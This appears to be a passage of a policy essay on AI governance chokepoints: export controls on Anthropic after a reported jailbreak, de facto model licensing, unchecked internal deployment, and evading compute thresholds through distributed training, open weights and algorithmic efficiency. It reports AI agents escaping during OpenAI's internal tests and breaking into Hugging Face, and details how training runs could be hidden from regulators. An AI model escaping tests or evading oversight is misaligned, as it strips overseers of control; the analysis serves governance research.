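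The government acted after learning of a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. Amazon had reportedly described one in a report to the administration, according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026). Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The directive gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of the evidence.

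The episode shows how strong a check on a hosted model can be. Anthropic could cut off all its customers the same evening, whereas a developer that has published its weights loses control of them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. But the order to use that control was a new decision about one company, and nothing about Fable 5's release triggered it automatically. The government ordered the model withdrawn even though it had helped to test it before release, working for weeks with Anthropic and others, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards.

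The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. On June 26 it announced that, at the government's request, only a small group of partners would get the model at first, and that it had told the government who they were. The company didn't want such government vetting to become "the long-term default", according to RANE. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly.

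Adam Conner, of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events amount to a licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal publication Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls it "de facto" licensing and complains that outsiders can't tell which models it covers because the administration hasn't published its framework. He makes the case at more length in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He says the steps together created a licence, though no single step did. The government decides which standards a model has to meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. And after what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order.

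A June post from *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already reached the same conclusion, calling the order an involuntary preapproval system. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) adds that the government could impose the same requirements through its contracts, since it buys from these companies as well as overseeing them.

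The administration describes its policy very differently. The order says the administration refuses to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the country's lead in AI. Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Two days after the signing, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) read this clause as ruling out mandatory review, though it said the government's new test could one day support such a system.

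The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. The disclaimer applies only to what that section of the order authorises. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, one of which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. So the order can be voluntary, as the administration says, while a developer that ignores it still risks losing its model to an export-control directive.

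A government request to delay a release works like a licence requirement if the government would respond to a refusal with an export-control directive, but not if it would let the release go ahead. The Anthropic and OpenAI cases don't settle which it would do, because Anthropic received a binding directive after its release and OpenAI agreed to wait. Still, a developer planning a launch would be unwise to assume that it can refuse, so I think Conner is right about the practical effect.

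This is a poor chokepoint, however. A licensing law would stop every covered model until it passed a known test. Here, officials decide case by case whether to intervene, without clear rules, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*. A distracted official could miss a dangerous model, and a developer can't find out in advance what would satisfy the government. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

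### Models that stay inside the company

These checks depend on the developer wanting to release a model. Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally on March 1 and plans to give it to trusted partners on September 1. Under the June order, the government's 30 days would begin on August 2, after five months of internal use. If the developer instead kept the model to itself, the 30 days would never begin. The developer could still ask the government to assess the model, since the order covers models under development, but it would have no deadline for doing so.

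This may already be common. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be safely released. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Mills cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, so it is hard to know how widespread this view is. But both companies clearly do have stronger internal models. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an OpenAI model that the public can't use helped to prove hundreds of other results.

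Keeping a dangerous model away from the public removes some risks, such as criminals using it to write malware, but the model itself could still do something harmful, or someone inside the company could misuse it. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's internal tests, and according to Mills unreleased models were responsible, so no release check could have stopped them.

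A stricter release check could further reduce the share of risky activity that the check covers, even if it still ran on every release. If releasing a model becomes slow and uncertain while internal use remains unchecked, developers have more reason to keep their best models for internal use.

Most of the tools on Ansari's list don't help much here either. Of the 60 ratings for how well they would work against a developer, 45 are "not applicable", because the developer in Ansari's analysis acts before anyone sends the finished model a request. The technology would often work on internal requests too, since a company can log its employees' use of a model as easily as its customers', but the company would control the logs.

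### What the law requires for internal use

California's SB 53 deals with internal use most directly. It applies to developers of models above a compute threshold, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also describe how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when they decide to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

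New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so the framework will probably have to cover internal use in New York too. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

These laws make developers write down what they do and tell the state about it, which is more than the June order does. But the developer runs the assessment and writes the summary itself, and it can start using the model without anyone's permission. A state official might read about a risky model up to three months after employees began working with it.

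The EU AI Act is harder to interpret. A company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model meets or will meet the Act's compute threshold, which can happen well before release. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that put them on the market. Its preamble suggests that a model doesn't count as on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An internal model that writes the code for a developer's products might not fit that description. Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds the Act covers internally deployed AI systems with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what those duties mean for running a model day to day.

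### Moving the check earlier

The obvious remedy is to check models before the developer starts using them, but it is hard to choose a point that every model has to pass and that the developer can't easily redefine.

A check at the end of training would be easy to put off, because training may have no clear end. Developers often save usable versions of a model along the way and keep training it after they have started to work with it, so a company could always say that training was still under way. The check would also come too late for some risks that arise during training, when the model may already be running commands and using tools.

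A check at first internal use is closer to what matters, but testers have to run a model to find out what it can do. The check would therefore have to allow testing and block all other use until the tests were done. A developer could exploit this exception by describing a lot of ordinary work as testing. The testing itself also has to be safe, since OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

A third option is to check the model each time the developer gives it more freedom. A small team could test a new model on isolated machines without asking anyone. The model would have to pass a test before it could use the internet, before hundreds of employees could work with it, and before it could change the company's own code or security systems. I think this is the most promising option, because these steps are easier to recognise than the end of training, and each one adds a specific danger. A company's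 systems can also control these steps. Google already refuses a certificate to programs that lack the right record, and a developer could similarly refuse network access to a model that lacks a passing test result.

Researchers produce many slightly different versions of a model, and fully testing each one would slow their work so much that they would look for ways around the tests or demand the kind of exception that Google made for machine learning. A developer could reserve full tests for models that are clearly more capable than the last one tested, or that have had a lot of further training, and run a quick automatic test on the rest. Someone would still have to set the amount of further training that triggers a full test.

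Waiting also burdens developers. If the government took 30 days to examine each model before wide internal use, a developer that relies on its newest models for research would lose a month of that work each time. It would also have to show officials a model it might never sell. But developers sometimes accept such delays. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

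The hardest problem is enforcing an internal check. Customers and journalists notice a public release, so a developer that skipped the check would soon have to explain itself, but outsiders can't see a model's first internal use. A government would need inspectors with access to the company's records, employees who can report violations safely, or a technical record of which models are running that the company can't rewrite. Without at least one of these, an internal check depends on the developer's willingness to keep it.

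## When a required path stops being required

A check can lose its value while it is still running. Release checks miss models that stay inside the company, and smugglers who lose one route for AI chips find another. A chokepoint lasts only as long as these conditions hold:

- The activity still needs the resource behind the path.
- Substitute routes are costly.
- Every practical route to the resource carries the check.
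- The gatekeeper can refuse passage and is willing to.
- Exceptions stay rare.

Several of the earlier cases broke one of these conditions. Attackers published malicious npm packages using tokens that still worked outside the checked route. A cloud provider can cut off an AI developer but may not want to if it has invested in that developer. People rarely question the condition that the activity still needs the resource, but it may be the least secure condition in AI, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute.

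### Kraakman's conditions

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who could have stopped someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. He had in mind mainly lawyers and accountants, whose help a fraudulent client often needs. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions, which come to roughly this:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties can't deter it.
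2. Gatekeepers don't have enough private incentive to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman's requirement that a gatekeeper reliably prevent misconduct covers much of the first list. A gatekeeper isn't reliable if wrongdoers can go elsewhere, or if it makes exceptions for good customers. Kraakman's other conditions are about whether conscripting a gatekeeper is worthwhile. They include the cost of detection, which the first list leaves out because a path can stay required even when the check on it is poor.

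Large cloud rentals probably meet the condition about incentives, since turning away a big customer is expensive. They do worse on reliable prevention, because a rich developer can buy its own chips.

When several gatekeepers share the work, none of them may see the whole problem. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a later law-review article, extends Kraakman's theory to business deals with several gatekeepers. It finds that dividing the work leaves gaps in US securities law, and suggests compelling the gatekeepers to cooperate. Combined reporting by cloud providers would address the same problem for a training run split between them.

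Zittrain's history of file sharing includes an example of a gatekeeper becoming unnecessary. Courts could once act against the companies whose central services helped people exchange copyrighted files. Newer programs let users exchange files directly, often with no central service to shut down. Grokster, a company that distributed such a program, lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but Zittrain observes that its defeat had no practical effect on the distribution and use of that kind of software.

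New chokepoints can form as old ones disappear. Zittrain expected regulators to turn to software developers instead, helped by consumers who were moving to more tightly controlled devices for their own reasons. Google's registration rule for Android apps is a check on developers, although Google imposed it without a regulator.

### When it pays to leave

An actor who cares only about cost will stay on the checked path as long as:

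**extra cost of the substitute > cost of the check + expected loss from what it reveals**

The expected loss is the chance of exposure multiplied by the damage it would do.

Suppose training a model outside the checked cloud services would cost $30 million more, while passing the check costs $1 million in paperwork and delay. A developer with no prohibited project will stay. Another developer has a prohibited project and would lose $100 million if the provider discovered it. If the check detects 20% of such projects, staying costs this developer $21 million on average, which is cheaper than leaving. If the provider raises the detection rate to 50%, staying costs $51 million on average, and the developer leaves.

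With these numbers, the weaker check catches a fifth of the prohibited projects and the better one catches none. The better check still does some good, because each evader has to spend an extra $30 million and some projects won't be worth that much. But a provider that looked only at its own records would see fewer violations and might conclude that the problem was going away.

Developers with the most to lose from exposure leave first, just as the teams most likely to fail an optional check are the most likely to skip it. A cheaper, faster check helps keep honest customers, but it does little to keep a developer worried about the $100 million.

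An overseer who improves a check should therefore also make leaving more expensive, for example by searching for people who use the substitute route. If the developer had a 30% chance of losing the same $100 million there, the total expected cost of leaving would be $60 million. The developer would then do better to stay, or to give up the project if it was worth less than $51 million.

### Training across many small sites

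For developers of large models, one possible substitute is to spread a training run over many small sites. The chips in an ordinary training run constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, over connections that carry 400 gigabits per second or more, so developers prefer to keep them together. DiLoCo, a family of methods that researchers introduced in 2023, needs far less communication. It works roughly like this:

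1. Each site gets its own copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on different data for a set number of steps.
3. The sites compress the changes they have made and send them to each other.
4. They average the changes, update every copy, and start again.

If the sites synchronise every 19 steps and compress their updates 150-fold, they send nearly 3,000 times less data than if they exchanged full updates at every step.

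In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates what it would cost to hide a large training run this way. Rahman tests the method against a strict proposed agreement under which countries would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. In the simulation, each site stays below that limit and has a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection, and the run can take up to about two years.

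| Target in FLOP | Sites | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The quality-adjusted figures come from a model with two steps:

**local-equivalent compute = operations performed × η**

**quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ**

Local-equivalent compute is the amount of computation that would have had the same effect in a single data centre. Rahman's targets refer to this quantity. The efficiency factor η is a product of up to four factors. Copies of the model drift apart between synchronisations, which wastes about 2% to 10% of the compute. Compressing the updates wastes about 1%. Averaging the work of many copies usually causes the largest loss, preserving between 15% and 90% of the value of the compute. If several sites share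 one copy of the model, compressing the intermediate results that pass between them also loses some quality.

The factor χ accounts for the size of the model. There is a best balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from, but a small site doesn't have enough memory for a very large model. The evader therefore has to train a smaller model on more text than is best.

In the 34-site example, the chips perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Multiplying by an η of 0.37 gives 1.0 × 10²⁵, and a χ of about 0.63 reduces this to 6.4 × 10²⁴. The evader has passed the EU's threshold, which is measured in operations, but a well-run data centre could have produced the same model with less than a quarter of the computation.

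At the top of the table, the penalty is much larger. The 4,706 sites contain about 75,000 H100s. In one data centre, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, those chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 38 days. Spread over ordinary internet connections, they could take two years and would produce a model equivalent to about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. That is Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Rahman notes that developers often train smaller models for longer because these are cheaper to run, so the adjustment is too harsh when the imbalance is modest. But the imbalance here is large, since this model would train on 51 times the ideal amount of text for its size.

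### How far to trust the estimates

The largest published run using DiLoCo, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. It achieved 146-fold compression with very little loss of quality. This was better than Rahman's simulator had predicted, so Rahman raised the simulator's default from 16-fold to 150-fold.

The most important factors in Rahman's model, though, come from experiments with no more than 16 copies of an AI model. Rahman extrapolates to as many as 250 times that number and says the precise figures are very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. With more cautious assumptions about sites that share a model, quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites falls by 49%. Rahman considers the basic finding that distributed training can cross the existing thresholds to be robust. This is easy to believe for 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes only two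 sites and is close to the scale of Covenant-72B's distributed training run. The $3.8 billion figure is much more speculative.

Rahman's assumption about time is also generous. Rahman says a six-month run would still pass the thresholds by a wide margin, but this can't be true of the cheapest networks in the table, which need about two years to reach their targets. In six months, the 34 sites would do about a quarter of the work. To finish in that time, an evader would need more than four times as many sites, because efficiency falls as the number of copies grows. Rahman also assumes that the evader has enough good text to avoid repeating any, which at the upper end means tens of trillions of words or parts of words.

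Even if the estimates are right, few developers would choose this route under today's laws. Fines under California's SB 53 go up to $1 million, so spending $3.8 billion to avoid the law would make no sense. Rahman agrees that the extra cost is unattractive at present. Under a ban, however, a developer who complied would lose the entire value of the model. Distributed training is therefore a much bigger problem for governments that want to prohibit large training runs than for those that only want to be told about them.

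### Finding a scattered training run

Slow internet connections would make the method much more expensive. Rahman estimates that reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $13 million in hardware with connections of 1 gigabit per second, $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. But a government would have to slow everyone's internet, because the sites could be anywhere. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data don't have this problem, since the company knows where its model weights are.

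Watching internet traffic probably wouldn't work either. A site could get by with under 40 megabits per second, which is less than an average American household's connection can carry. Its operators could also encrypt the data and vary the timing to make the traffic look ordinary.

Rahman thinks a limit on memory would be more useful. Registration rules have so far depended only on a cluster's computing speed, which gives an advantage to older chips that have a lot of memory relative to their speed. Fifty of Nvidia's A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for the H100s, so they can hold a much larger model. If clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes also had to register, an evader would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly 50% more.

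New training methods could weaken this limit. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a system in which each machine trains only one block of a model and never holds the rest. In the best run, a machine needed about 0.2 gigabytes for its block's training records, compared with about 100 gigabytes for the whole model. The result was almost as good as ordinary training of the same kind of model. But the model was tiny, and methods that work at this scale often fail at larger ones. The company behind the work also wants to promote decentralised training.

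A registry that tracked each chip's location would be a stronger measure. It would be especially effective here because scattered training wastes so many chips that an evader would have to acquire far more of them than a normal developer, without being detected. But most existing chips lack the features needed for tracking, and recent methods allow an evader to combine old, untracked chips with new ones.

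Rahman also recommends rewards for whistleblowers. Installing and repairing machines at hundreds of sites would take many people, any of whom could report the operation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. Investigators could also look for unusual purchases, and inspectors who found one site might find evidence leading to the others. They would have to act against many sites at once, though, because the newest versions of DiLoCo keep working when some sites disappear.

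These measures discourage leaving the checked path, mostly by raising the chance of detection. They seem much more effective against companies than against governments. Rahman rates both the registry and whistleblower rewards as highly effective against private groups, but rates no countermeasure above medium against a state, which can hide its purchases and punish informants.

### When the same model needs less compute

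Developers can also escape a compute threshold without hiding anything, because better training methods reduce the compute that a given level of capability requires. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, then:

**years until it falls tenfold = ln 10 ÷ ln g**

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of this yearly factor that range from 3 to 60. At 3, the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold in about 25 months, and at 60 it does so in less than seven. With a sixfold yearly gain, towards the lower end of the range, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 months and with 10²⁴ in about two and a half years.

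Cheaper chips matter less. If the computing power a dollar buys grows by 37% a year, an estimate Rahman uses, a tenfold drop in cost would take about 13 months instead of 15.

Better methods would also make scattered training much cheaper. Rahman estimates that hiding a run equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP takes $3.8 billion of hardware, while hiding one equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP takes $31 million. So if an evader could use every improvement that leading developers make, a tenfold drop in the compute those developers need for a particular model would cut the cost of secretly matching it more than 100-fold. This overstates the drop in cost if developers keep their best methods secret, or if those methods work badly across small sites.

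Some evidence already suggests that the thresholds are falling behind. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that many had used far less.

California's threshold therefore excludes most of these models, although Anthropic would still have duties as a developer if even one of its models exceeded it. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of them.

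backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Someone replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a fair point, but it doesn't help much if an agreement is supposed to cover every model that advances the frontier.

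Governments can keep lowering the threshold, but each cut makes the sites that need monitoring smaller and more numerous. Barnett thinks that if efficiency gains continued unchecked, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible at some point, for example if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett therefore argues that governments that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would also have to restrict some research. Such restrictions would be much harder to enforce than a rule about data centres, because a researcher can carry an idea across a border.

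Another possibility is to limit something closer to capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that developers set shared limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would commit not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

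A developer can't get around such a limit by finding a training method that uses less compute, since the limit applies to the result. But Kaplan points out that the measure doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The measure is also much harder for outsiders to check. A cloud provider can count chip-hours from its bills, but outsiders without access to the model would have to rely on the developer's figures for its loss.

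### Weights that anyone can download

An open-weight model is the cheapest substitute, because someone else has already paid for the training. Barnett says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but that a single cluster of a few GPUs can run the trained model.

The weights of a leading open model take up about a terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the model would fit on a cluster too small to need registering, even under Rahman's memory limit. To control the use of such a model, a government would have to monitor far more machines than it would to control only training.

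Publication is also permanent. A company can fix a badly configured cloud service or revoke an old npm token, but it can't retrieve a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to stop the spread if a developer had shared the weights with only a few people, but they would find it extremely hard to verify that nobody had made another copy.

Deleting a model before release may not solve the problem either. Training normally creates many copies on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that all of them have been deleted. Barnett therefore argues that governments should try to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, including any that could substantially help someone build such a model.

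Publishing a model's weights makes checks on access nearly useless for anything that model can do, but a developer can still control access to a more capable model that it hasn't published. Open weights remove the chokepoint only up to a certain level of capability. That level rises with each better open model and never falls, and users can raise it a little by giving an old model new tools.

### Which losses can be undone

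Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and judges how reversible each would be:

| Reversibility | Ways to lose control |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer; developing a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing models that can operate and spread by themselves |
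| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Operators defeating hardware monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

The pattern makes sense because nobody can unlearn a better algorithm or recall a published model, but a government can find a chip, and a new government can accept inspections that the last one refused. However, the ratings are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. For example, the table rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but Barnett writes that the widespread proliferation of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible.

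Lost chips may become less of a problem over time, because they eventually fail or become obsolete. But better algorithms would let the remaining ones do more.

Barnett recommends that governments act before they are sure they want restrictions, since nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips or how much algorithmic progress would be too much. The recommendations include keeping chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places and building location checks into new chips. Governments could also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large cloud companies, which would keep the chips in data centres that are easy to find.

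The ranking is a reasonable guide to which of these measures are urgent, because a government can strengthen weak enforcement next year but can't undo a release it failed to prevent.

### Why large sites still matter

Leading developers still need large data centres. Suppose a new model needs 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of California's threshold. At 40% utilisation, that is about 35 million chip-hours, or nearly five months' work for 10,000 H100s. A site of that size uses more than 12 megawatts before cooling and is hard to hide. McCandlish's figure also counts only the compute for each training run, and companies need many more chips for experiments and for serving customers.

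Some efficiency improvements also depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new model design saves only about 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. To the extent that real improvements work like this, a small developer who copied a large company's methods would gain less from them, and estimates based on the largest models would exaggerate how quickly small ones are catching up. The effect is probably modest for a developer with a tenth of the compute.

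A method that makes training ten times as efficient lets a small developer build what only a large one could build before, but it also lets the large one build something better. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, as Barnett acknowledges, so the most capable models will probably continue to come from them. A government that wants to know what the leading developers are doing can therefore keep watching large sites and adjust its threshold as the frontier moves.

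A government that wants to prevent anyone from gaining a particular dangerous capability has a harder task, because the compute needed for that capability keeps falling even if the leading developers stop advancing. If a dangerous model needed 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement fell sixfold a year, it would drop below 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two and a half years. By Rahman's figures, someone could then train the model in secret at two small sites with about $1.6 million of hardware.

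## The power of whoever controls the check

A check on a required path spares an overseer from ordering every inspection. For the same reason, the people who use the path get no fresh chance to object. If whoever runs the check later wants it to look for something else, a new rule or a longer list may be enough. The worry can be set out as an argument:

1. Control of a required path gives leverage over everyone who uses it.
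2. The controller can change the purpose of the check at low cost.
3. The people who use the path can't leave it.
4. So the controller can use the check for purposes they never agreed to.

Anyone who can refuse passage along a required path has leverage, but how much depends on how long others could manage without the path. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists switching costs, inventories, and the time needed to approve a supplier or build new capacity as factors. A data centre that already has all its chips can ignore an export ban for a while, whereas a company that uses a model through someone else's servers can lose access the same day.

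A check that only collects information is often easy to repurpose. Banks sent SWIFT messages to move money, but after September 11 the US Treasury needed only subpoenas to use them. Similarly, a government that collected cloud providers' customer records to find secret training runs could easily use them to learn which foreign companies were close to finishing a rival to a domestic model.

Refusal can also take little effort once a broad legal power exists. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites legal commentators who say the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 was the first use of export controls against access to a running model. The Biden administration had written a specific rule on exporting model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main duties took effect. The general power behind the rule remained, so the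 department needed only a letter to apply it in a new way.

Whether customers can leave a provider depends on who they are and how long they have. Three companies control two-thirds of the world's cloud computing market, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), so a start-up that leaves one will often end up with another. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) points out that even a state with legal authority over a service may have no practical way to change providers without disrupting it.

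Rich governments can usually stop relying on someone else's chokepoint eventually. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny service in a crisis afterward. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own satellite systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that coercion encourages users to leave and that repeated coercion makes them leave sooner. Misusing a chokepoint can therefore ruin it for its original purpose. But an overseer can't remove the danger of misuse by making the path easy to leave, because the people it most wants to catch would probably leave first.

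### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls, and US officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which the government announced in April 1993. It would protect calls from everyone except the government. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes how this system, called key escrow, was meant to work:

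1. Two telephones agreed on a temporary key for the call.
2. The chips exchanged a data package that contained a locked copy of that key and a chip's serial number.
3. Investigators tapping the call intercepted the package and read the serial number.
4. They gave the number to two escrow agencies, each of which held one share of that chip's permanent key.
5. They combined the shares, unlocked the temporary key and decrypted the call.

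Americans remained free to use other encryption, so the government's leverage came from export law. Strong encryption counted as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad, but they could export products with Clipper freely. The government also agreed to buy a significant number of AT&T's telephones, but no other company produced a full product based on the system. In 1994 Blaze, who then worked at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access.

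The export rules applied to sales abroad, but they had already weakened encryption for Americans too, without any domestic ban. Jarvis and Martin explain in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that instead of making two versions of a product, manufacturers often made only the weaker one.

Some critics worried less about the officials who proposed Clipper than about their successors. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the free encryption program PGP, warned the Senate in 1996 that democracies sometimes elect very bad people. If such a government could watch all its opponents, he said, "It could very well be the last government we ever elect." The digital-rights group EFF recalls that the White House had promised investigators would need proper "legal authorization" to get a key. But the White House never adequately explained what would stop overzealous or corrupt officials, according to course material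 from MIT OpenCourseWare (2005).

Clipper never spread widely enough to test those limits, so it is evidence of how much distrust such a system can cause, not of actual abuse. Nor does it show that civil-liberties arguments win, since Jarvis and Martin conclude that the industry's argument that key escrow would limit its growth abroad was decisive. They interviewed only about a dozen people, some of whom had reputations to protect, but their explanation is plausible. PGP had also spread around the world by then, so anyone who distrusted Clipper had a free substitute.

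### Nvidia and the kill switch

A similar argument broke out over AI chips in 2025. On July 31, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export restrictions. About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume selling it in China. According to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025), the regulator cited unnamed American experts who said Nvidia had mature technology for locating its chips and disabling them remotely. It also mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking chips, which the Chip Security Act would require.

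Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. It cited Clipper as a warning and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It did not object to optional monitoring software that customers control.

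The dispute mixed together mechanisms that give their controllers very different powers:

| Mechanism | What the controller can do | Likely harm from misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | Learn roughly where a chip is | Reveals where a company keeps its chips |
| Key escrow | Read encrypted messages | Exposes private communications |
| Remote shut-off | Stop a chip from working | Halts the owner's work, perhaps at many sites at once |

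Nvidia's objections are strong against remote shut-off and much weaker against location reporting. A ping can't stop a chip or read its data, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out in defence of the bill. But the Fund goes too far in claiming that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. Under the text it quotes, the law just can't be read as requiring features that could impair a chip. A chip designer could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and Congress could require one later. Foster's planned licensing bill would be a step toward such a requirement.

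The Fund also argues that location checks need only a software update. That makes them easy to introduce, but a later update might extend them just as easily. The best protection is probably to let owners inspect each update and decide whether to install it, although a smuggler would then refuse the location check too.

Even unfounded suspicion can reduce sales. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that Nvidia sees tracking and backdoors as one problem, because both could make foreign customers distrust its chips. China wants to depend less on foreign chips, so its regulator had a reason to raise doubts about Nvidia's chips whether or not those doubts were sincere.

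### Privacy and the law

Monitoring compute would be broader than Clipper in one respect, because it would cover customers whom nobody suspects. Under key escrow, investigators needed probable cause and a warrant before decrypting someone's calls. Cloud records and location checks would cover every large customer to find the few worth investigating. Jarvis and Martin cite research suggesting that general surveillance can make people censor themselves.

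The usual reply is that these checks collect much less than a wiretap does. A location check doesn't reveal what a chip is computing, and hashes could let an inspector verify records without reading them. The checks also apply mostly to large companies with lawyers. This is a good answer while thresholds stay high, but if better algorithms force governments to lower them, monitoring would reach universities and small businesses, and perhaps eventually people with a few graphics cards at home.

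American courts have limited one attempt to license software. Daniel Bernstein, who had written a small encryption program, sued after failing for years to get permission to export it. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code was speech. She found the export rules unconstitutional, partly because they set no deadline for decisions and made no provision for court review. The Clinton administration moved the rules to another department, and Patel struck them down again, although the government won a delay while it appealed. Another judge had dismissed a similar challenge by the programmer Phil Karn.

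These cases matter more for a licence to publish a model than for a duty to report chip-hours, since reporting doesn't stop anyone from publishing. A court would also have to decide whether model weights count as speech, as source code does. Still, Patel's objections are useful to anyone designing a blocking check, because a gatekeeper with no deadline can effectively refuse by delaying its decision indefinitely.

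### Companies as public enforcers

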